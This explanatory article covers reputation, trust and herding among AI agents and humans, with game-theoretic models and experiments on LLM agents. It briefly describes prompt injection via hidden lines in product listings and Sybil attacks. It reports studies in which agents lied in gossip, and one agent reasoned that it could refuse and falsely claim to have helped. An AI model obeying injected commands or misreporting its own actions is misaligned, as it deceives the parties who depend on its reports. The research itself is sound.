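# Reputation, Trust and Herding in Communities of AI Agents and Humans

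## What are communities of AI agents and humans, and what do reputation, trust and herding mean in them?

Communities of AI agents and humans are groups on online platforms where both programs and people post, vote, trade and judge one another's work. Research on them is new, and most of its questions come from older research on human groups: how members decide whom to deal with, and when the crowd's choice is worth following.

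An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts on its own over many steps, for instance by posting, buying or submitting code. The language model only turns text into more text. Other software carries out the actions the model writes, such as opening a page or sending a message, and returns the result as input for the next step. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it instructions and can stop it. The operator of a personal assistant is usually its user, while one company may operate thousands of agents.

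### How agents take part in a platform

An agent sees a platform only as text in its prompt, the input that the model reads before it writes. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the software developer Willison (2026) described how agents join and use Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The operator sends the agent a link to a file of instructions, which includes commands for registering an account, reading posts and adding comments. The file also includes an entry for the agent's list of recurring tasks, under which the agent fetches another file from the site and follows its instructions if at least four hours have passed since the last visit.

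Whatever the platform returns, whether a post, a vote count or a private message, enters the agent's prompt as text, just as the operator's instructions do. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants a command in ordinary content and the model obeys it as if the operator had given it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of a product description with a hidden line ordering the reader to buy. Ratings have a milder version of the same problem. A score of 4.8 stars reaches an agent as a few characters, and the agent can learn how the score was produced only if the platform supplies that as text too.

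Four kinds of platform matter here. On the forum Moltbook, agents upvote and comment on one another's posts much as people do on Reddit (Fortune, 2026). Marketplaces include prediction markets such as Polymarket, where traders buy and sell contracts on future events. Language-model agents now trade there, according to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). On code repositories such as GitHub, contributors propose changes to shared software, and users show approval by giving projects "stars", which are counted publicly. General social media such as X were built for people, but agents post there too.

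Millions of people already use personal agents. According to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), over 10 million users in the US and Canada set up its agent, Muse, within about six weeks. About a quarter of them used it on any given day, most commonly for shopping. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after previously limiting them to those paying $100 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

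### Five terms and one purchase

Suppose a café owner's agent has to order a year's supply of paper cups. Two suppliers, Alder and Birch, sell them on a marketplace where other buyers' agents have left star ratings and short reviews.

Reputation is information about someone's past conduct that third parties hold and act on. Alder's and Birch's ratings are their reputations. The café's agent has never dealt with either firm, so it relies on the experience of agents that have.

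Trust is willingness to depend on another party at some risk to oneself. The agent trusts Alder if it pays for the year in advance. Reputation often leads to trust, but either can easily exist without the other. If the agent pays only after each box has arrived and passed inspection, it may choose Alder for its five stars while the café risks very little. If the café owner has told the agent to buy from a cousin's new firm, the agent may pay up front even though the firm has no ratings.

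Conformity is an individual's tendency to adopt the position it sees most others hold. Suppose the agent prefers Birch after comparing prices and delivery terms, then reads that 80% of buyers chose Alder and switches. The switch may be reasonable, since the other buyers may know something about Birch's cups. To measure conformity, a researcher has to give the same agent the same choice both with and without showing it what most others chose.

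Herding is a shift in a group's choices towards what others chose and away from what each member would choose alone. A 90% share for Alder is not by itself evidence of herding, because 90% of the agents might have picked Alder even with the ratings hidden.

A cascade is a run of choices or messages in which each one makes the next more likely. For example, each order for Alder raises its sales count, which makes another order more likely. Economists have modeled cascades since 1992, when Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published their models. A small version shows why sensible buyers can all make the same mistake.

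Suppose the buyers choose one after another, and each has a private hint about which supplier is better, such as a sample box, that is right two times in three. Each also sees the earlier choices, and follows its own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two buyers both take Alder, the third should take Alder whatever its own hint, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth buyer therefore learns nothing new from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is every buyer after that. The first two hints are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The crowd therefore settles on the worse supplier with probability (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five. This is better than the one-in-three error rate of a buyer on its own, but a hundred buyers who pooled their hints would choose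 the better supplier almost every time.

### How agents differ from people as group members

Most of this would hold if every buyer were human. Four features of AI agents change the dynamics.

**New identities are easy to create.** *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's account of the forum's exposed database in early 2026, traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 each. The site didn't limit how fast agents could be registered, so a short script could have created millions more, and it couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. On the cup marketplace, Birch's owner could register 300 buyers and have each leave five stars. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to sway a vote, a rating or a discussion. A supplier with terrible ratings could also return under a new name. People already do both, but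 they have to find email addresses and write plausible reviews, and agents make that work easy. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of mixed populations typically treat artificial agents as independent, even though a company or interest group may own many of them and coordinate what they do. An owner may not need many agents to influence a group. The paper cites an experiment in which a small fraction of bots behaving at random made a network of people markedly better at coordinating, and an owner with worse aims could use the same kind of influence.

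**Many agents run on the same model, and so err together.** Begin and colleagues measured this with ten agents, all on one small open model (Llama 3.1 8B), that traded in a simulated market on questions with two possible answers. The agents' errors correlated at 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. To see what that costs, they used a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters to which a group is equivalent:

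effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. In the experiment, accuracy stayed flat from five agents to forty. The market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

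This is easy to confuse with herding, and the experiment helps to separate the two. When agents on the same Llama model answered alone, with no market, their errors still correlated at 0.59, so most of the agreement existed before any agent could follow another. Begin and colleagues trace much of it to preference optimisation, the training stage that pushes a model towards answers that human raters or a scoring model rank higher. In one family of models, that stage alone raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The two problems need different remedies. For the café, hiding the ratings until buyers have made up their minds would weaken herding, but it would do nothing about forty agents that all misread the same clause in Alder's contract.

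Mixing models ought to help there, though it is unclear by how much. Begin and colleagues found that, across four families of small open models, the correlation between agents on different models fell to 0.40. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation is due to forecasting itself, since an unlikely event makes every competent forecaster wrong in the same direction. Yet the paper gives the usual range among people as 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 ten people are worth about 3.6 independent forecasters. These are older models, and newer ones may well be more alike, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

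**Memory lasts only if it is written down.** The documentation of OpenClaw, the free assistant software around which Moltbook grew up, says the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". A long-term memory file loads at the start of each session, and a fresh session also loads the notes from today and yesterday. The agent has to search for anything older. If the long-term file grows too large, the software shortens the copy that goes into the prompt. An agent that received crushed cups in March will hold them against Alder in June only if a note about them was saved and is then loaded or found. Agents with such patchy private memories probably rely more on public ratings than people would. One advantage of written memory over human memory is that it can be copied exactly. OpenClaw can import the memory files of other assistants, so one agent's record of its dealings with a supplier can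 pass to another word for word.

**An operator may step in at any time.** Some products build this in. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price drop on a television its user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Elsewhere an operator can rewrite the agent's instructions, edit its memory files, or write a post and publish it under the agent's name. The model can change too. Forlini reports that OpenAI now routes a Dot's tasks to different underlying models to save computing power. An agent's ratings stay with its account even if the model, memory and instructions behind it all change overnight, whereas a human seller will be much the same person next month.

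### When a group of agents counts as a society

Agents need more than a shared server to form a community in any interesting sense. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed four properties that an "AI agent society" must have, and for each they described a system that lacks it.

*Individualised objectives* means that each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even when these conflict with other agents or with the platform. The objectives can be the same, as when all traders want profit. *Rules and governance* means that a platform sets what agents may do, what they can see and what happens when they break the rules. Agents that meet occasionally on the open internet, with no shared protocol or way to settle disputes, don't meet this condition. *Autonomy* means that the agents themselves make most of the decisions. Conventional trading algorithms don't qualify because they execute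 strategies that people wrote, and Lee and colleagues would call a group of them a society of trading firms. *Scale and complexity* means a large population in sustained contact. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few, and a chatbot with billions of users doesn't qualify either, because its separate conversations never influence one another.

Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system meets this standard for a full AI agent society. One simulation had 10,000 agents, but they shared cooperative goals under rules the designers had fixed. Experiments with competing sellers include conflicts of interest, though often between only two agents. Moltbook has many agents, but its public record does not show how far they made their own decisions or whether they had stable goals of their own.

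Lee and colleagues offer these four properties as a definition, and they allow that the list may be incomplete. The definition covers only agents, whereas a mixed community here means any group on a shared platform in which both AI agents and humans take part. Groups that lack one or more of the four properties can still herd. The list is most useful for judging how far evidence applies, because a result from two agents in a fixed game may not hold for thousands of agents with different operators. Meta says it plans to have billions of Muses working together in one network, each serving its own user. That network would come closer to the full definition than anything Lee and colleagues examine.

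Their clearest example of a group that is not a community is a software team with a planner agent, an executor that writes the code and a reviewer that checks it. All three serve one goal, and none has interests it could pursue against the others. Reputation matters little in such a team, because the executor gains nothing by passing off bad code as good and the planner cannot switch to another executor.

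Errors still spread through the team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's faulty output becomes the next agent's accepted input, and how agents on the same model are less able to catch the fault because they share the same blind spots. If the same three agents worked for three different operators and submitted code to a public repository, with each operator wanting its own changes accepted, the reviewer would also have to decide whose work to trust, which never came up inside the team.

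## When does reputation make it worthwhile to help a stranger?

Suppose a reviewer on a public code repository spends an hour checking a stranger's work. The stranger benefits, but the two may never deal with each other again. Game theorists study choices of this kind with the repeated donation game. Each round pairs the players at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up c points so that the recipient gains b points, where b is larger than c, or can refuse, which leaves both scores unchanged. Helping counts as cooperation and refusing as defection. If c = 1 and b = 5, each act of help raises the group's total by four points but lowers the helper's score by one.

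In the donation game, no pair of players meets twice, so a player can't repay the person who helped them or punish the person who refused. Any reward for the donor has to come from a third party who has learned what the donor did. Helping those who have a record of helping others is called indirect reciprocity.

### When help pays for itself

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a version in which each player alternates between donor and recipient. Suppose that everyone sees every act, that the game has no fixed end, and that all players follow a "grim trigger": they help as long as nobody has ever refused, and after a single refusal nobody helps again. A donor who helps now pays c, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. Later points count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each round of delay. The donor's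 total is then

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) ÷ (1 − γ²)

A donor who refuses gets nothing now or later. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 5, the discount factor must be at least 0.2 for helping to be worthwhile. At 0.9, a donor who helps can expect a total of about 18.4 points, compared with zero for refusing. At 0.1, the donor would lose about half a point by helping. If the donor gave up 4 points to help instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 0.8. The discount factor can also represent the chance of another round, so a one-in-five chance is enough when c = 1 and b = 5.

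Cooperation unravels if everyone knows which round is the last. In round 100 of 100, the donor has no later round in which to earn a reward, and so refuses. The donor in round 99 can foresee this. Since the next donor will refuse whatever happens, help in round 99 earns nothing either. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and all the way back to round 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that constant refusal is the only equilibrium here, even when every act is public. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own. (They use a stricter version, which must also hold after any possible history of play.)

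Even in an endless game, a donor does better to refuse if only the donor and the recipient see what happened. They will never meet again and nobody else knows, so the donor's future income is the same either way and refusing saves c. This is true however large the benefit is, even at b = 500.

Gossip can restore cooperation. After each act, the recipient sends the whole group a message about what the donor did. If these messages are true, players can act on them as if they had seen everything themselves, and cooperation is again possible when γ ≥ c/b. In the proof, recipients gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth, because their future income depends on what others report about them, not on their own reports. A small bribe or a grudge could therefore be enough to make them lie.

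Even with honest gossip and a high discount factor, universal defection remains an equilibrium. If everyone else refuses to help regardless of anyone's record, a donor who helps loses 1 point and gets nothing in return. A group can sustain cooperation when γ ≥ c/b, but this condition doesn't explain how strangers would start cooperating. Zhu and colleagues then tested whether language-model agents do.

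### Image scoring and its flaw

The grim trigger is useful in a proof but would be a bad rule for a real community, because one refusal, even an accidental one, ends all help for everybody. A practical rule has to withhold help from the offender alone. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced the best-known early attempt at such a rule, image scoring. Every player starts with a score of 0, gains a point for each act of help and loses one for each refusal. Each player's strategy sets a threshold, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least that high.

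In their simulation of 100 players, each player took part in an average of 2.5 interactions per generation, and those with more points left more offspring. After 166 generations everyone used a threshold of 0, which means they helped newcomers and anyone else whose record was not negative. They also used a simpler model to show that players must know the scores of more than a fraction c/b of the others. With c = 1 and b = 5 this is again 20%, but here it measures how much players know rather than how much they value the future.

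This makes cooperation harder to sustain in large groups. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up, on average, 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

Cooperation also came and went in the longer simulations. Players who checked scores drove out defectors. Once nearly everyone was helping, players who helped indiscriminately did just as well as those who checked, so their numbers could grow by chance. Defectors then returned because they could exploit these indiscriminate helpers.

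Image scoring has a deeper flaw, which Nowak and Sigmund themselves noted: players who refuse to help low scorers lower their own score. Suppose Bill has a score of −1 because he refused to help someone, and Ann, whose score is 0, must decide whether to help him. If she refuses, as the rule requires, she saves 1 point but her score drops to −1. Cara, the next donor Ann meets, sees only the −1 and refuses to help her, so Ann misses out on 5 points. Ann would have done better to help Bill. If everyone reasons like this, defectors get help and the score no longer deters anyone. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to give help they meant to give.

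The same problem affects the rule that Zhu and colleagues use in their proof for gossip. Under that rule, donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has ever reported for refusing, and recipients report only whether the donor helped. A donor who properly refuses an offender would therefore be reported too, and would do better to break the rule and help. Their conclusion still holds, because the problem disappears under the same condition if donors also take into account whom the reported donor refused. Refusing an offender then loses a donor nothing, while refusing a deserving recipient saves c now and loses b in the next round, so helping is worthwhile when γb ≥ c.

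### Judging whom the donor refused

Image scoring is a first-order rule because it judges the act alone. A second-order rule also considers the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule considers the donor's reputation as well. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) describes four well-known rules that differ only in how they judge a donor who faces a recipient with a bad reputation.

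| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under simple standing or stern judging, Ann can refuse to help Bill and keep her good reputation. Of the four norms, only these two keep cooperation stable when everyone agrees on everyone's reputation.

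Both belong to the "leading eight", which the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in 2004. They paired every rule for acting on two reputations with every rule for judging up to the third order, 4,096 combinations in all. Only eight both produced high levels of cooperation and resisted takeover by players with other strategies. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) describes what the eight have in common. Anyone who helps a good player gets a good reputation, even if their own was bad before, and anyone who refuses a good player gets a bad one. A good player who refuses a bad one stays good. The shared rules leave three cases open: a good player who helps a bad one, a bad player who helps a bad one, and a bad player who refuses a bad one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives eight possible rules.

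These results depend on the donation game, and many real interactions have different payoffs. In a "snowdrift" game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift, and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested 1,048,576 pairings of an action rule with a judging rule across a wide range of two-player dilemmas. All of the leading eight remained stable in every prisoner's dilemma, the class that includes the donation game. Only one of the eight, consistent standing, remained stable in every dilemma when errors were very rare.

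Under consistent standing, a player in good standing should help the good and refuse the bad, and a player in bad standing should help everyone. Players who follow this rule are judged good, and all others are judged bad. Peña and colleagues found this match between conduct and judgment in every pairing that was both highly stable and highly cooperative. Image scoring lacks it, because a player who follows the rule by refusing to help a bad player loses her own good standing.

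### When observers disagree

All of this assumes that a community has one shared opinion of each member. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to having a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations. Without such an authority, people see different things and sometimes misread them.

Suppose everyone uses stern judging and Ann mistakes an act of help by Bill for a refusal. She now thinks Bill is bad, and when they meet she refuses to help him, as the rule requires. Cara saw Bill's act correctly, so she thinks Ann refused a good player and concludes that Ann is bad. Cara later refuses to help Ann, and everyone who still thinks Ann is good now thinks Cara is bad. All three now have a bad reputation with someone, although none of them broke the rule.

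*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated this process for each of the leading eight, with c = 1 and b = 5. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an act, and observers misread 5% of what they saw. Opinions ended up no better than random under stern judging, and everyone came to regard everyone as bad under another of the eight.

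They then let each rule compete with unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors in a population of 50, where players tended to copy whoever was earning more. Four of the eight, including simple standing and stern judging, were in use less than 1% of the time. These four give a bad player a good name for refusing to help another bad player, so defectors could clear their names by refusing one another. Consistent standing was in use 89% of the time. Even so, average cooperation rarely rose above 65%, because groups recovered from each disagreement so slowly that others built up.

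Murase and Hilbe found a more general limit, which is that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if players' opinions are statistically independent. If Ann cannot infer Cara's view of Bill from her own, she cannot predict whether Cara will approve of a refusal to help him. Her best policy is then to help either everyone or no one, depending on the average benefit of helping. Players gain nothing by discriminating between good and bad recipients, and if no one discriminates, a good reputation brings no benefit. The stability of cooperation therefore depends on how much more likely Cara is to think well of Bill if Ann does.

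The proposed solutions either bring opinions closer together or make disagreements less damaging. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) adds a period of gossip in which one player's opinion of a third party replaces another's. Enough gossip brings the group close to the shared opinions that older models assumed. In this model, gossip spreads mistaken opinions as readily as correct ones, but it stops the conflicts that disagreement causes.

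Another repair needs neither gossip nor a central authority. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) have observers judge each player on several acts and tolerate some bad ones. Under the rule "look twice, forgive once", observers judge a player bad only if two acts both look bad. If they misread 5% of acts, they will judge someone who always helps as bad only once in 400 times, but they will also judge someone who always refuses as good almost one time in ten.

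Players who sometimes meet again can also use their own experience of each other. In simulations in *Reputation or personal experience?*, a tolerant strategy that combined reputation with personal experience sustained cooperation under more rules than reputation alone, and its advantage grew as errors became more common.

A platform that shows everyone the same score removes most disagreement, but one false rating then misleads everyone. Agents built on the same model may agree even without a shared score, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Bill might then get a bad reputation he doesn't deserve, but Ann and Cara would not fall out over it. Reputation can only discipline a group whose members largely agree, and Murase and Hilbe describe that agreement as a kind of conformity. This is in some tension with the earlier example of the two cup suppliers, where buyers choose better if they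 form their opinions independently.

### What agent platforms may lack

The theory assumes that players keep their identities. A bad reputation doesn't hurt a defector if it can return under a new name and others treat newcomers as good. At a discount factor of 0.9, a player who refuses every time and then changes its name can expect about 23.7 points, against 18.4 for one who always helps. Treating newcomers as bad would stop this, but honest newcomers would then have to help others before anyone helped them. Easily created identities are already a problem for ratings of AI agents. An agent can also keep a good reputation after the model that earned it has been replaced.

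Honest reports are just as important, and the proof for gossip secures them only because recipients have no stake in what they say. That condition can easily fail on a platform where one operator may run both the donor and the recipient and can profit from having them praise each other. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies in which simulated players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. The players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. If everyone ignores the reports, donors are back in the game where only two parties know what happened, and refusing to help is the only equilibrium of that game.

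Helping is also worthwhile only if the agent has a long enough future. An agent that an operator creates for a single purchase and then deletes has a discount factor of zero, which falls short of even a threshold as low as 0.2. An agent with a known shutdown date faces the last-round problem. But the operator usually remains after the agent is gone, so if the platform attaches reputation to the operator instead of the agent, even a short-lived agent's conduct can affect how others treat that operator's next agent.

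## Do language-model agents build reputations and act on them?

In most experiments so far, language-model agents help strangers more often when others can learn what they did. The size of the increase depends heavily on the model, and some of the help has little to do with reputation. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who followed their analysis of the donation game with experiments. They gave the agents no central score, so reputations could form only through gossip.

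### Gossip among nine agents

The ALIGN system (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) gives each agent two modules, which are separate prompts to the same model. The donor uses the action module to decide whether to help the recipient. This module receives the agent's own past encounters and a public log of all messages so far. The recipient uses the gossip module to pick one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and write a public message of under 150 words about what the donor did. Each agent also writes private reflections on its encounters, which it can read later. Only the donor and the recipient see the act itself, so other agents can learn about it only from the log.

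Zhu and colleagues told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that its only goal was to maximise its own points. They did not tell the agents to cooperate or track reputations, but they did point out that messages were permanent and that future partners might act on them, so the agents didn't have to discover for themselves that reputation could matter.

In the main test, nine agents played 36 rounds with c = 1, b = 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. One pair met per round, and each pair met once. The agents expected the game to continue indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues ran the test five times with each of eight models. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and four were chat models, which answer directly. The table shows how often donors helped in this test and in two variants, one where the agents knew which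 round was the last and one where the discount factor was 0.1.

| Model | Type | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
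| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |

In theory, helping can benefit the helper only in the "Gossip" column. In the other columns, nobody else learns of the act because there is no gossip, a known last round makes cooperation unravel, or 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner matched the theory in every column, and o4-mini nearly did. Results for some other models varied greatly from run to run. For example, Qwen's 69% has a standard error of 24 points.

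GPT-4o mini behaved differently from the other models. Gossip raised its rate of helping from 36% to 99%, but the model helped almost as often when the agents knew which round was the last. It also helped every time at a discount factor of 0.1, when the future benefits of a good reputation could not make up for what it gave away. Perhaps the mere mention of a community and of permanent messages makes this model generous, whether or not a reputation is useful.

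The agents' records were also very short. In groups that always helped, agents earned one point per act of help and the average image score was 4, so each agent was a donor only four times. Records of this length can show that strangers can start cooperating, which the theory could not settle, but not whether they would recover from the disagreements that built up in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. Also, where everyone helps, no agent has to judge a donor who rightly refused to help an offender, the case that image scoring got wrong.

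Zhu and colleagues tried three other settings. In one, both players chose at the same time whether to help each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's cooperation rate again rose from 0% to 100%, but Llama 4 Maverick's reached only 17%. In an investment game, the investor's stake tripled and the other player decided how much to give back. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner invested nothing without gossip and an average of 70% of its resources with it. Kimi invested nothing in either condition.

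The last setting was a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by making poor goods. Buyers could choose a cheap standard product or an expensive customised one, which was the better buy only if the seller had made it well. Once buyers could post reviews, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% to 99% among DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner agents, and the share of customised purchases rose from 8% to 95%. Among o4-mini agents, sellers already made high-quality goods 82% of the time without reviews, and reviews barely changed this, but buyers chose customised products 72% of the time with reviews, up from 27%. GPT-4o mini agents, which had been generous in the donation game, made high-quality goods only 13% of the time even with reviews.

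### Freeloaders, liars and one-digit ratings

A group that always helps is easy to exploit, so Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never posted a message. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated, which is the most direct evidence that the agents acted on individual reputations. But this agent was also easy to punish, because it never reported the donors who refused it, so refusing it did not harm their own reputations.

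In a harder test, two colluding liars always refused, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the liars. Agents could check the log against their own experience. An agent that had just met one liar and then read the other's praise of it had reason to distrust both. Such checks work only if enough honest reports remain, and one operator on a real platform could register hundreds of accounts, far more than the two liars in this test.

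Some agents made false reports even when no liars had been planted. One Gemini agent praised a donor who had refused to help, announcing that "Jack cooperated this round!" A Qwen agent condemned a donor who had helped, and advised others not to help him.

Cooperation suffered more when donors could publish their own version of events. Among Qwen agents, it fell from 69% to zero, and donors reported their own actions truthfully only 36% of the time. One Qwen agent reasoned that nobody had a track record in the first round, so it could refuse, claim to have helped and leave others unsure whom to believe. Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation dropped from 94% to 15%. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still helped every time and reported it truthfully, and o4-mini helped 94% of the time. This version is closer to real marketplaces than the original game is, because sellers there can nearly always describe themselves.

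Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, cooperation on o4-mini fell from 98% to 20%. When they all knew that 1 meant approval, it returned to 99%. Four other models still did worse with digits than with words, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary ratings can't fully replace open-ended gossip. The evidence for that is weak, because each of the four drops is at most slightly larger than its standard error, including the largest, Qwen's from 69% to 36%.

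There is much better evidence that reputation signals need an agreed meaning. Words already have one, because the models learned from human text what praise and criticism imply. A platform that uses stars or points has to make sure every agent interprets them the same way.

### Written records and the choice of partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system in which agents can avoid bad partners and return to good ones, which they could not do in ALIGN. After two agents meet, each writes a short description of the other, with a score from −1 to 1. Each then decides whether to stay in contact and whether to gossip to others. Each agent also keeps a description of how others probably see it.

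The study tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some instructed to care about the group and others to look after themselves. The first game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the second a voluntary scheme to save energy, and the third an investment game in which the recipient could break a promise to share the proceeds. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, with parts of the system removed.

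| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputation records | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip hardly mattered in RepuNet, although it was essential in ALIGN. This is probably because RepuNet agents could meet the same partner again and remember how it had behaved, so they needed less news from others. Their gossip also gave little warning about bad partners, since about 90% of it was positive. One agent, for instance, told another that it found a third agent's view of the energy scheme "remarkable".

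Most of the benefit came from the written records. Agents that gossiped but stored no reputations did much worse, which fits the earlier point that an agent's memory lasts only if something saves it. With records, cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off those with low scores. But RepuNet prompted the agents for a rating and a decision about contact at every step. The experiment shows that agents can use a reputation system they are given, but it did not test whether they would set one up themselves.

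### Different models, different societies

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had found large differences between models before either of these systems appeared. Groups of twelve agents played a donation game over ten generations. Each agent started with 10 units, and recipients received twice what donors gave up. Donors saw how the recipient had recently behaved. Each generation lasted twelve rounds, after which the six richest agents survived and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

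Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned far more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Over the generations, Claude's strategies became more elaborate. Some took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others, information that a second-order rule requires. GPT-4o's strategies became more distrustful and risk-averse. When agents could also pay to punish one another, Claude groups earned still more, while groups of the other two models gained nothing. Even among groups using the same model, some became cooperative and others did not, depending on the strategies they happened to start with.

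*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the design can't establish that successful strategies spread because they were successful. A model may instead tend to write a more generous strategy, or a more suspicious one, each time it reads and revises earlier ones. A researcher could separate the two explanations by choosing the survivors at random and checking whether the strategies still change in the same direction.

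A later comparison suggests that group averages are a poor guide to how agents make such choices. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine models. Each player faced a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours on a network and saw their choices from the previous round. Cooperation differed markedly between models, even though the incentives were identical. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, but its agents were more alike than people were. On a regular grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 7 percentage points, compared with 17 among people. The agents also responded to their neighbours' choices differently from how people did.

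### Training agents to care about their reputation

All these agents relied on what a language model had already learned. Two projects from 2026 instead trained other kinds of neural networks on the points they earned in the game. These networks started with no information about praise or blame, so they show how hard it is to learn the value of a reputation from scratch.

Helping is hard to learn because its reward is indirect. Suppose a learner helps Bill. Bill gives it a good rating, so Cara helps it later. The learner then rates Cara, which affects how others treat her, and so on. Standard training methods run many games and identify choices that tend to precede high scores. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), agents trained this way failed to adjust to their partners' reputations, and in the main test they ended up helping almost no one.

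Lin and colleagues have the learner follow the route explicitly. From public observations, it first builds a model of how each of the others gives and rates. It then calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would affect everyone's reputation and, in the end, its own points. For a single step, the effect of Ann's reputation on Bill's is a product of three terms:

(change in Bill's gift per point of Ann's reputation) × (change in Ann's rating of Bill per unit of his gift) × (change in Bill's reputation per point of her rating)

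If the three terms in a chain are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their product is 0.1, so a rise of 0.1 in Ann's reputation would raise Bill's by 0.01. The method multiplies the terms along every such chain, including chains that run through other players, and adds the products.

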